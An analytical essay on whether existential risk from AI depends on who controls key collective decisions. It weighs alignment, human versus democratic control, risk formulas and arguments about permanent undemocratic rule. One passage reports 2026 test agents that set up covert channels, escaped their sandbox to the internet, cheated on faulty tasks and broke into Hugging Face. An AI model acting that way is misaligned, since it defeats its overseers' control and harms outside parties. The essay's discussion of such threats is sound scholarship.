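# Does existential risk from advanced AI depend on who controls humanity's collective decisions?

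## Existential risk, human control and democratic control

Existential risk from advanced AI is the risk that AI systems able to match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, including governing, will cause human extinction or otherwise permanently ruin humanity's future. Much of the writing about this risk concerns systems that stop doing what their makers want. Other writers, many of them critics of the technology industry, see the danger in the people who control the systems. The two camps often misunderstand each other, partly because authors use "existential", "control" and "democratic" to mean different things.

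An AI can be under human control without being under democratic control. Suppose a company with five owners builds an AI far more capable than any person or government. The AI does exactly what the owners tell it to do, never deceives them, and stops when they tell it to. The project has succeeded completely as engineering, but everyone else's safety now depends on what five people want. Nobody outside the group can overrule a decision, or even learn of it if the five keep it secret.

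*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that introduced the concept, describes a small group that controls the first superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and chooses its goals. If the system grew powerful enough to take over the world, the future might reflect only the "idiosyncratic values" of its owners or designers. Bostrom counted this as an existential risk, depending on what those values are.

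### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Bostrom defined an existential risk as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later replaced the second half with the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Under either definition, an outcome that everyone survives can still count. One of his four classes of existential risk, "flawed realization", is a future in which humanity reaches nearly the highest technology possible but in a way that nobody can ever put right. The loss has to be permanent. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover.

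The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides such catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, where civilisation remains intact but in a terrible form that it cannot leave. This is usually called lock-in, which means that nobody can any longer change a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, from within. Ord also sorts dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. In the familiar type, some people want the dystopia and enforce it on the rest. The dystopia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as an example, and rule by five cruel owners would also be of this type.

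Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will die out eventually anyway, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so extinction as such cannot be the test for existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, offer an example closer to the five owners. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Although the eruption causes the extinction, most of the damage occurs when the regime takes power.

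Their second example is harder because there is a slight chance of escape from the regime. The loss is then not strictly permanent, but it is plainly the kind of event one would want to prevent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. With invented numbers, if a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5 per cent, the takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 5. If the hope of escape later disappears, the loss of the remaining 5 is a second catastrophe. On this definition, a critic of the five owners does not have to prove that nobody could ever remove them.

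All of these definitions rest on some view of what is valuable. The EA Forum entry notes that for a classical utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by total happiness, even a world where everybody lives like the most privileged people in today's richest countries might count as a dystopia if it were permanent, because far more happiness had been possible. *Democratising Risk* argues that such abstract definitions mask moral assumptions, and proposes bringing deliberative democratic processes into the study of catastrophe. This seems fair, because deciding what "desirable" means goes a long way towards deciding whether rule by five people is a catastrophe.

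Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, keep the structure of Ord's definition but change what humanity stands to lose. They define an existential catastrophe as the permanent destruction of humanity's ability to develop and exercise two "moral powers", a term from the political philosopher John Rawls. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which people use to judge whether their society is fair. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which they use to form and pursue their own idea of a worthwhile life. Extinction would destroy both powers, and a permanent dystopia plausibly would too. This definition brings existential catastrophe closer to politics, but not every loss of democracy would count as one. The subjects of five kindly owners might still judge their rulers unjust and live as they pleased, while having no say in any important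 collective decision. Porter and Gibbons also doubt that justice requires democracy.

### Alignment

An AI is aligned when it pursues the aims that its developers and users intend, and misaligned when it pursues other aims. In one of the clearest examples of misalignment, an early one from Bostrom, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Nobody in the example intends harm, but the designers have made a mistake about the AI's goals, and the AI is powerful enough for that mistake to be fatal.

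The AI that serves the five owners does not have this fault, because it is aligned with them. Alignment is a relation between a system and some set of people, which could be any set. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan objects that by making alignment the central problem, the field assumes that the challenge is technical rather than political. He has a point about the five owners, but it is less clear that he has one about the calculating device, which would be just as likely to kill the members of a parliament as a billionaire.

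### Three kinds of control

Human control is the ability of some human or group to direct, correct or stop an AI system. It does not have to be democratic, since five owners who can switch the system off have human control of it. Human control is also distinct from alignment. Engineers may keep control of a misaligned system for as long as they can shut it down, and even a system that behaves perfectly is outside human control if nobody could stop it.

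Parliament could instead pass a law that gives the switch to a minister, whom voters can dismiss at the next election and whose orders a court can strike down. Most people would reasonably prefer this accountable government to the five owners. But before the next election, the minister might give an order that no successor could undo. She might also keep the programme secret, so that it never became an election issue. And foreigners cannot vote for or against her, though the AI may affect their lives just as much.

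Democratic control requires more than human control. It is the ability of the people affected, as political equals, to set the agenda, make the decision, and later reverse it, either directly or through accountable representatives. It depends on human control, since a vote to switch off a machine has no effect if nobody can switch it off. But humans can be in control without democracy. Malik (2024), in *Fear of Democracy as Fear of Technology*, recalls H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, in which a world government ends an atomic war and then rules as a benign dictatorship. Humans control everything in the novel, but the governed have no part in decisions and, as its King Egbert says, "will show their consent by silence."

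People most easily overlook the agenda-setting part of the definition, because AI companies do sometimes ask the public for its views. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes a ladder that measures how much power a "unilateral authority", such as a company that can decide without anyone's approval, has handed to a democratic process. Its running example is a set of rules on how far an AI may try to persuade people.

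| Level | Role of the democratic process | The rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company writes them alone. |
| 1 | Informs | A public process makes recommendations, which the company interprets. |
| 2 | Specifies | The process produces finished rules, which apply unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure it set beforehand. |
| 3 | Binds | The company must apply the rules if that is feasible. |
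| 4 | Starts automatically | A known event, such as the deployment of a new model, triggers a binding process. |
| 5 | Governs itself | The democratic system also decides when and how such processes take place. |

At level 1 the company decides whether to consult the public, what to ask and how to use the answers. In Anthropic's 2023 project *Collective Constitutional AI*, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed and rated principles for an AI to follow, and the company trained a research model on an edited version of them. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a model that it deployed. The public therefore had some influence on the principles used in training, but it was not asked whether Anthropic should build more powerful models.

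Binding votes have the same weakness if somebody else picks the question. The five owners could promise to obey a world assembly on every matter they put to it, then ask it only about the AI's tone of voice, keeping their promise without giving up control of anything important. Levels 4 and 5 begin to fix this, because the owners lose the power to choose when a vote is held and, eventually, what it is about. Ovadya and colleagues do not recommend moving to a higher level in every case, because a process whose participants are badly informed, or that hostile groups can manipulate, may bind everyone to a poor decision. They also note that one company can be at different levels for different matters. A high level on a small question is therefore weak evidence of a high level on large ones.

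### Key collective decisions, and access to AI

The large decisions about advanced AI are key collective decisions, meaning choices that bind everyone and are hard to reverse. One is whether to build superhuman AI at all, since people who opposed it would have to live with the result. Another is what aims such an AI serves, because a system strong enough to resist correction could keep its first aims indefinitely. A third is who may command it, because whoever does can use it to stay in command. In the case of the five owners, five people have made all these decisions for everyone else. How politely a chatbot declines a request is not a key collective decision, because a company can change that next month, and deciding it without a vote does little harm to democracy.

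People in the industry also use "democratising" AI to mean giving more people access to it. Ovadya and colleagues rightly distinguish this from their own subject. The five owners could give everyone on Earth a free copy of their AI without asking anyone whether that was wise, and nobody could recall the copies if they proved dangerous. An electorate could vote to confine a dangerous system to a single guarded laboratory, which would keep access narrow under democratic control.

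There is a political argument for wide access to AI. Malik recounts a 2015 interview in which Elon Musk and Sam Altman, two of the founders of OpenAI, said they favoured many AIs over a few. When the interviewer asked whether this would help a "Dr Evil", Altman answered that such a person would gain more if only a few people controlled the technology. He may be right, but owners who grant wide access can also withdraw it. Emails that OpenAI released in 2024 show another founder, Ilya Sutskever, telling Musk that the organisation should become less open as AI developed, and Musk agreeing.

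### The quarrel since 2023

The present dispute took shape in the spring of 2023. In March, Musk and many people working on AI signed a letter calling for a pause in its development. On 30 May, a second group signed a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, together with Altman and Demis Hassabis, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, put the total at more than 350. The organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice such fears, so it did not address who should reduce the risk, or on whose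 authority. Several signatories ran the companies that were building the systems, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

Critics answered that the danger lay in the industry. A reply in The Nation, an American magazine, called the warning a marketing strategy that also helped the leading firms to dictate the terms of regulation. It complained that the public has almost no part in deciding what gets built or why, and concluded that "Silicon Valley, not AI, is the existential risk to humanity." Malik wrote that AI's problems are "not existential, but social", and warned against an "Egbert manoeuvre", in which a few people declare a technology too dangerous for democratic pressure and keep it for themselves. O'Sullivan has since described the talk of superintelligence as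 a strategy for power. Such critics may mean that permanently losing democracy would itself be an existential catastrophe, that it would make one more likely, or that the technology itself poses no existential danger. These claims need different evidence. The Nation article makes grave charges of surveillance, exploitation and support for brutal regimes, but it does not argue that the harm would be permanent, as Bostrom's and Ord's definitions require. A company director's motives also do not show that a warning is false. Hinton and Bengio signed the warning too, and in September 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which would be a strange statement to make to investors if the only purpose were to sell.

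In March 2024 Malik judged superintelligent machines to be a long way off and found that the models of the day had negligible understanding of the real world. AI systems can now do things that would have been hard to believe then. Between May and July 2026 OpenAI tested agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, inside an isolated software environment. Some found unexpected ways to exchange messages, reached the internet, and cheated on faulty tasks that they could not complete honestly. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack in July, and later that month OpenAI revealed that its own agents had caused it. OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards, so for a time human control had failed. In September Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, called the risk from existing models low, but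 put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic had no solution to the alignment of superintelligent AI and was not close to one, which means that one of the leading companies does not yet know how to build the five owners' perfectly obedient machine.

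## Three readings of the claim, with a worked example

The claim that existential risk from AI depends on who controls humanity's collective decisions can mean at least three things. On the constitutive reading, permanent loss of democratic control is itself an existential catastrophe. On the causal reading, who controls the key collective decisions affects the probability of an existential catastrophe. On the exclusive reading, the risk depends on who controls those decisions and not on the technology.

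A person can accept the constitutive and causal readings and still reject the exclusive one. Suppose that permanent rule by the five owners would be an existential catastrophe, and that an elected assembly would be less likely than the owners to cause such a catastrophe. Both could be true even if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence follow instructions. If either group then built one, it might kill everyone, and its failure to follow instructions would be part of the reason.

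The constitutive reading does not imply the causal one either. If a democracy and an oligarchy were equally likely to lead to permanent undemocratic rule, that rule could still be a catastrophe, even though who is in control now would not affect its probability. Such equal odds seem unlikely, but only evidence could rule them out.

### What would refute each reading

The constitutive reading is mostly a claim about value, so a convincing counterexample could refute it but no measurement could. The counterexample would have to be a permanent undemocratic order in which humanity had plainly kept its long-term potential. One candidate is the version of the example in which the five owners are kind.

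The causal reading is an empirical claim, and a weaker one than it looks, because it does not specify which controllers are safer. If historians showed that legislatures, dictators and company boards, faced with the same dangerous technology, went ahead equally often and took the same precautions, that would be strong evidence against it. Evidence that small secretive groups are more careful than electorates would support it, although most people who hold the causal reading expect the opposite. If the constitutive reading is true, evidence that oligarchs tend to make oligarchy permanent also supports the causal reading, but almost by definition, because permanent oligarchy would itself count as a catastrophe. A cleaner test is whether control affects the chance of extinction, which nearly everyone counts as a catastrophe.

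The exclusive reading is the easiest to refute, because it takes only one pair of cases with the same controllers but different technology and different risk. Five unaccountable people could not exterminate humanity with a spreadsheet program, but they might be able to with advanced AI.

It is unclear whether anyone holds the exclusive reading. Taken literally, The Nation's conclusion that Silicon Valley, and not AI, is the existential risk comes close. So does the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*. He retells a television episode in which a superintelligent yogurt takes over the US government, and suggests that the yogurt stands for the economic and political elite that AI will create. Oligarchy and tyranny, he writes, "may not be much better than AI Armageddon". But he also writes that what matters is "not only" whether humans control the AI, but who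 controls those humans. He calls the danger from such an elite a tail risk, and his reasons for fearing it include several features of AI itself. AI automates thinking, so displaced workers may have no better jobs to move up to. A few firms can sell it everywhere in the world, for almost any purpose, and its military uses draw those firms and the state together. If these features help to make AI dangerous, the technology is part of the explanation.

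The constitutive reading consists of a definition and a value judgement, so people who argue about AI risk might rely on it without mentioning it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down arguments from Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, which they sorted into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and values. Across all topics, speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions and value judgements implicit, compared with about 9 per cent of their factual claims. The study also compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and judged that 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, mainly over causes and forecasts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether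 people could recover from its failures. However, the guests of one podcast are not a fair sample of the industry's critics, and a debate with more political theorists might centre much more on disagreements about values.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster researchers rarely treat danger as a property of one thing. An earthquake is a risk to a city if the city lies in an earthquake zone and its buildings would fall down. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, which first appeared in 2018, apply this to the end of civilisation:

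Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, or "what kills us". Vulnerability is a weakness in human social, political, economic or legal systems that makes people more likely to succumb, or "how we die". Exposure is the number and kind of points where the two meet. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) uses the same equation and illustrates it with a car crash. A driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, the exposure by choosing safer roads, and the vulnerability by wearing a seat belt. The paper adds that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction", so the equation shouldn't be expected to take actual numbers. A longer version divides the result by people's ability to cope afterwards.

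The apocalypses in the title of Liu and colleagues' paper are boring because they need no spectacular hazard. One small shock, or a long series of them, might bring down an already fragile society. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 report in which the United Nations office for disaster risk reduction took up this idea. The office examined 302 hazards and identified ten that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes when combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures.

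On this view, whether a technology is an existential risk depends on the society it exists in. *Democratising Risk* calls it naive to ask whether something is an existential risk, and argues that it is better to ask how much it adds to the likelihood of extinction in a given state of the world. Liu and colleagues mention AI surveillance, which could help catch someone engineering a pandemic but could also help a totalitarian regime identify targets.

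Asteroids are a hard test for the view because nobody controls them. Liu and colleagues class humanity's exposure to them as "ontological", meaning that it comes from living on Earth. But they class the lack of an asteroid defence programme as a vulnerability by omission, since the technology existed and nobody had deployed it. Whether an asteroid of a certain size ends civilisation may therefore depend on whether a government funded a defence programme decades earlier. This partly supports the view, but it gives little reason to blame a lack of democracy, since a dictator could fund the programme and a parliament could refuse. Liu and colleagues also concede that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. The same is presumably true of a large enough asteroid.

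Nuclear weapons fit the view better. A warhead is equally powerful whoever owns it, but the chance of an accidental war depends on arrangements that people chose. In the United States the president alone can order a launch, and launching on warning relies on detection systems that can fail. Liu and colleagues call this an intended vulnerability, because the state accepts a higher chance of an accident in return for readiness. They quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who pointed out that the weapons would not deter anybody if they had no chance of going off. *Democratising Risk* describes how the threat of sudden war served to justify giving one president the power to launch, an arrangement that Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy".

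This example supports the causal reading, because requiring several people to agree to a launch could change the risk without changing the weapons. It also counts against the exclusive reading, because a president with sole command of cannons instead could start a terrible war but could not end civilisation. The United States is also not a dictatorship. Its voters choose the president, but they have no part in a launch decision that could kill most of them.

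A democratic society can also be vulnerable. *civilizational vulnerabilities*, a forum summary of a later paper by Bostrom, describes a "semi-anarchic default condition" in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The obvious remedy is closer policing, but *Democratising Risk* objects that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance system Bostrom discusses.

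The three terms are hard to apply consistently to AI. Liu and colleagues mention AI among the technologies that pose existential hazards, list it again as a form of exposure, and list misaligned AI as an intended vulnerability. A more serious difficulty is that a misaligned superintelligence, unlike an asteroid, could look for gaps in a society's defences. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* reserves the word "threat" for hazards of this kind, which have intent to exploit a vulnerability. The more capable the superintelligence was, the less difference the society's other strengths would make, and in the worst case they would make none, as with the physics experiment.

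### A formula for the two routes

AI could lead to catastrophe by disobeying everyone or by obeying a few people. A simple formula covers both routes:

P = b[mc + (1 − m)wl]

P is the probability of an existential catastrophe from advanced AI. The chance that someone builds the AI is b, the chance that it is misaligned is m, and the chance that a misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe is c. The AI is aligned with probability 1 − m, and an aligned AI leads to permanent undemocratic rule with probability l. The last term, w, is 1 if such rule counts as an existential catastrophe, as it does on the constitutive reading, and 0 if it does not. The formula multiplies the terms for each route, misaligned and aligned, then adds the two results.

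Research on AI risk gives some support for treating the routes separately. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 86 academic documents and created separate categories for AI that acts against human interests, the concentration of power among those who possess AI, and the erosion of democracy. They recorded these risks without judging their plausibility. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that even if the United States won a race to superintelligence, the resulting distribution of power would be unlikely to preserve liberal democracy. Anyone who accepts this argument should set l well above zero.

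The numbers below are illustrative. They show only which changes matter, and are not even guesses at the real values. *Democratising Risk* warns that figures can make subjective guesses seem scientifically credible.

| Illustrative case | b | m | c | l | P if w = 1 | P if w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few controllers | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.323 | 0.095 |
| Broad control | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.057 | 0.030 |
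| Few controllers, lower l | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| Alignment nearly infeasible | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| Alignment nearly infeasible, lower l | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.815 | 0.812 |
| Alignment nearly infeasible, lower l and b | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.515 | 0.513 |

With few controllers and w at 1, the misaligned route contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the aligned route, in which the machine does what its owners want, contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The sum is 0.34, and multiplying by 0.95 gives a risk of 0.323. The aligned route accounts for about seven tenths of that risk.

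Broad control lowers P to 0.057. This assumes that the public would be more likely to refuse to build the AI, would insist on more safety work if it did build it, and would keep the power to change its mind. Those assumptions are too optimistic about the public, because people sometimes knowingly choose danger. Liu and colleagues give the example of New Orleans, where the American government spent billions on rebuilding after Hurricane Katrina although it knew that the city would remain unsafe.

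Lowering l alone, from 0.3 to 0.05, reduces P in the few-controllers case from 0.323 to 0.133. Most of the benefit of broad control in this example therefore comes from stopping the owners of an obedient AI from ruling forever. Halving m alone would only reduce P to 0.304, because the owners of each additional aligned AI could use it to rule permanently. Even perfect alignment would leave P at 0.285. In general, better alignment lowers P only while c is greater than wl. If l were 0.6 in this example, better alignment would slightly raise P.

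Someone who rejects the constitutive reading would use the last column, where w is 0 and the risk is 0.095 with few controllers and 0.030 with broad control. The causal reading still holds, since control affects whether anyone builds the AI and how carefully, but who has control makes much less difference to the risk. Zero is an extreme value for w, though, because it means that even the cruellest permanent tyranny doesn't count as a catastrophe, which it would under Ord's definition. One could instead set w to the share of permanent undemocratic regimes that are bad enough to count.

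### When alignment is nearly infeasible

Now suppose that almost nobody could align an advanced AI, however hard they tried (m = 0.95), and that a misaligned one would almost certainly be fatal (c = 0.9). With few controllers, P rises from 0.323 to 0.827. The controllers are the same people, just as eager to build the AI and just as likely to abuse an obedient one. Only the technology has changed, so the exclusive reading is false in this example.

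Lowering l to 0.05 now gives a risk of 0.815. The same reform cut the risk by more than half when alignment was easier, but here it barely helps, because only one AI in twenty is obedient enough for anyone to rule with. Cutting b to 0.6 as well gives 0.515. When alignment is nearly infeasible, who is in control affects the risk almost entirely through the decision whether to build. A public right to refuse to build the superintelligence would therefore still reduce the risk substantially, and by much more than a public vote on its aims.

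Even so, 0.515 is a terribly high risk. To bring it back to the 0.057 of the broad-control case, the public would have to reduce b, the chance of building the AI, to below 7 per cent. *Democratising Risk* criticises much of the field for treating halting technological progress as infeasible. Anyone who assumes this sets b near 1, and so rules out the one way control could still reduce the risk much.

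P is zero if b is zero, whatever the other numbers are, so a defender of the exclusive reading might reply that the decision to build alone determines the risk. That is right in a sense, but the reason for refusing to build would be that the machine was very likely to kill everyone, which is a fact about the technology. If voters did not know that m was 0.95, they might well choose to go ahead.

### What the formula leaves out

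Treating the terms as separate numbers hides how they depend on each other. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* argues that success in alignment may increase the danger of concentrated power, because a perfectly obedient AI is a better tool for concentrating power than an unreliable one. Suppose that the few controllers halve m to 0.1, and that the greater reliability of their AI raises l from 0.3 to 0.4. P then rises from 0.323 to 0.390, even though alignment has improved.

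Uncertainty causes a similar problem. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with m at 0.95 and c at 0.9, or fairly safe, with m at 0.05 and c at 0.1. Then m and c each average 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25. But the average of the two products is 0.43. Somebody who estimated each term separately and multiplied them would miss much of the risk, because misaligned AI is most deadly in the worlds where AI is hard to align.

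The formula also divides the future too neatly into AI that escapes control and AI that serves a few rulers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that a government can gain control at the people's expense, but that several parties can also lose control at once. It cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a failure in these services could hit many companies at once. In the confusion that followed, a small group might seize power permanently. The formula leaves out this possibility because it counts a misaligned AI as harmless unless the AI itself causes a catastrophe.

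The formula leaves out some routes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes misalignment from harmful human use, in which a system may carry out a destructive purpose accurately. The formula gives no weight, for example, to an owner ordering an aligned AI to make a plague. The paper also has a separate term for existential outcomes that arrive without any prior disaster. People might hand over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this process with an abrupt takeover. And because b multiplies everything else, the formula assigns no risk to AI that falls short of "advanced", though Liu and colleagues argue that much narrower systems could contribute to a catastrophe.

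Finally, P is zero if nobody builds the AI, but refusing to build it can carry other risks. *Democratising Risk* argues that the response to a danger can be dangerous too. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require surveillance that a regime seeking permanent power would want to inherit, and a world without advanced AI would have to deal with pandemics and asteroids without its help.

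## Whether permanent loss of democracy is itself an existential catastrophe

On the constitutive reading, permanent undemocratic rule would itself be an existential catastrophe. The argument is that an existential catastrophe is any event that permanently destroys humanity's potential, that this potential includes self-government, and that permanent undemocratic rule would end self-government.

The last premise is only a definition, and the middle one is true if the rule really is permanent. But the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Self-government may be just one part of humanity's potential, along with knowledge, friendship, art and good health, in which case losing it would not mean losing the whole. A defender of the argument has to show that self-government matters so much, or that so much else depends on it, that a future without it would be worth only a fraction of what it could have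 been.

A critic of rule by a few could also argue that preventing a permanent loss of democracy might deserve an enormous effort, whether or not that loss is an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* questions why anyone should care only about "drastic" losses of potential, when certain distributions of power, values or institutions may become effectively permanent within our lifetimes.

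### Permanent tyranny

The case is strongest when the rulers are cruel. The unrecoverable dystopias Ord has in mind hold "little or no value". In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction". In a 2008 post on Econlib, an economics site, he gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. In *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both numbers are guesses, and Caplan told readers who feared for their own future that they were taking him too seriously.

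Neither Ord's description nor Caplan's remark covers undemocratic rule in general. Ord describes a terrible result without mentioning any form of government. Caplan's remark is about totalitarian governments, which, unlike most undemocratic governments, try to control almost every part of life.

Ord's book does suggest a broader argument. *Democratising Risk* explains that he takes humanity's potential to be all the futures open to it. He hopes that people will first make themselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what to do with the future. Rulers who permanently banned that discussion would do humanity more harm than their present policies suggest, because nobody could find and correct their mistakes. This is a good reason to value open argument and the power to change course, but a weaker reason to value elections, since a tolerant autocrat could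 permit the discussion and even act on it.

### The goodwill of a master

A republican, in the philosophical sense, would object to the tolerant autocrat too. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this tradition, holds that people are unfree whenever somebody dominates them. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the powerful party to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A tax that citizens can challenge in court and repeal at the next election interferes with them without dominating them. A master who never gives an order still dominates his slave, because he could give one tomorrow. Pettit also gives the example of a horse that isn't free even when its rider lets it go wherever it likes, because the rider still holds the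 reins.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a superintelligence that likes people and looks after them. He argues that humans would be its pets, however kindly it treated them. They would have to guess what it wanted and avoid annoying it, a position he thinks many women and employees will recognise. His argument applies equally well to five kind owners of an obedient AI.

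Pettit's theory, unlike Ord's description of dystopia, explains what would be wrong with a permanent ruler who did no visible harm. But it doesn't settle how bad the permanent loss of democracy would be. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees. Most people who ever lived had a lord, a king, a husband or an owner with arbitrary power over them. If freedom from domination were nearly all that mattered, their lives would have had almost no value, which is hard to believe.

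A republican could answer that whether something is an existential catastrophe depends on what the future might have been, so past lives are irrelevant. That is fair, but the best future without masters would then have to be many times better than the best future with them. Someone who thinks of a future with masters as comfortable slavery, as Sparrow does, may well accept that, though someone who puts more weight on happiness or knowledge probably won't.

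### Present-day Hanoi, everywhere and for ever

Democracy might disappear even without a coup or a superintelligence. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is democracy a fad?*, notes that states have existed for about five thousand years and that dictatorship was the norm until the last two hundred. He tentatively adopts an explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Industrialization made elites less afraid of democracy, since a crowd can divide up a landed estate much more easily than a car factory, and factory owners can threaten to build elsewhere. It also made elites more afraid of refusing democracy, because workers gathered in cities and governments needed mass armies. Garfinkel expects full automation to undo both changes. Elites would no longer need workers or conscripts, and a population living on welfare payments would have strong reason to demand a share of the machines.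 Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, likewise treats modern democracy as the product of unusual conditions that may not last.

In the discussion under the essay, Garfinkel estimated a roughly four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in proper democracies in a thousand years than today, assuming at least a million people still exist then and still largely govern themselves. A commenter replied that this sounded like a four-in-five chance of global authoritarianism that lasts indefinitely, which might itself be an existential catastrophe.

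The reply overstates the forecast. A world with a few surviving democracies would satisfy Garfinkel's condition, and so would one in which democracy had declined and was about to recover. Garfinkel agreed that the forecast was bad news, since massacres, famines and repression have been much more common under dictatorships, but he denied that it implied dystopia. He wrote that most people alive today live under dictatorial governments, and that for most of them daily life is not a boot on the face. The average person in Hanoi, the capital of one-party Vietnam, does not feel that she is living through a catastrophe.

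The commenter answered that if the whole world stayed like present-day Hanoi forever, that would very plausibly be an existential catastrophe. He argued that even a perfectly bearable future can rule out the vast majority of the value that people could otherwise have attained. He was not saying that Hanoi is awful or that he would hate to live there.

However, the example combines two losses, the lack of democracy and the lack of any further improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best future humanity could reach is worth 100, today's Hanoi repeated forever is worth 10, and today's Copenhagen repeated forever is worth 12. Humanity then loses 90 with Hanoi and 88 with Copenhagen, even though Copenhagen is democratic, so almost all of the loss comes from the lack of improvement. *Democratising Risk* makes a related complaint about Bostrom's definition, under which a billion years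 of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe. Many people would find that absurd, and they should be equally wary of using Hanoi to show that democracy is what matters.

A fairer test would let the undemocratic world grow richer and learn more, as Vietnam has. Losing democracy would be sad but not catastrophic if that world could eventually reach 90, but the commenter would be right if it could never get past 20.

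There are reasons to expect a low number. Garfinkel thinks that the average dictator has worse values than the average person, and that a democracy would probably consider a wider range of values before making decisions with lasting consequences. The commenter added that free exchange of ideas may help people reach more accurate views over time. If Garfinkel and the commenter are right, permanent undemocratic rule would probably waste most of humanity's potential. But this is a prediction about how such rulers behave, and the constitutive reading is supposed to hold even if they behave well.

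### Three hard cases

A dictator whom nobody can remove could still rule the whole world well, ending poverty, protecting minorities, and mostly leaving people alone. This would not be a dystopia as Ord describes it, but all her subjects would be unfree under Pettit's theory.

If a benevolent dictator is mortal, somebody will succeed her, and her subjects will not choose the successor. Suppose that each time a good ruler is replaced there is a 10 per cent chance that the new ruler is a tyrant, and that tyrants always arrange for other tyrants to follow them. The chance of permanent tyranny is then about 65 per cent after ten successions and about 88 per cent after twenty. Cotton-Barratt and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of lost expected value, so on their definition a benevolent dictatorship that nobody can end is very dangerous.

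The arithmetic doesn't apply if she never dies and never changes. Her subjects then lack only self-government, so this version is the purest test of the constitutive reading. Calling it an existential catastrophe means holding that self-government is worth more than everything she provides. Some people will think so, but it's hard to see what argument could persuade those who don't. She might also choose to give power back one day. As long as that is possible, the loss is not strictly permanent, although her subjects can do nothing to make it happen sooner.

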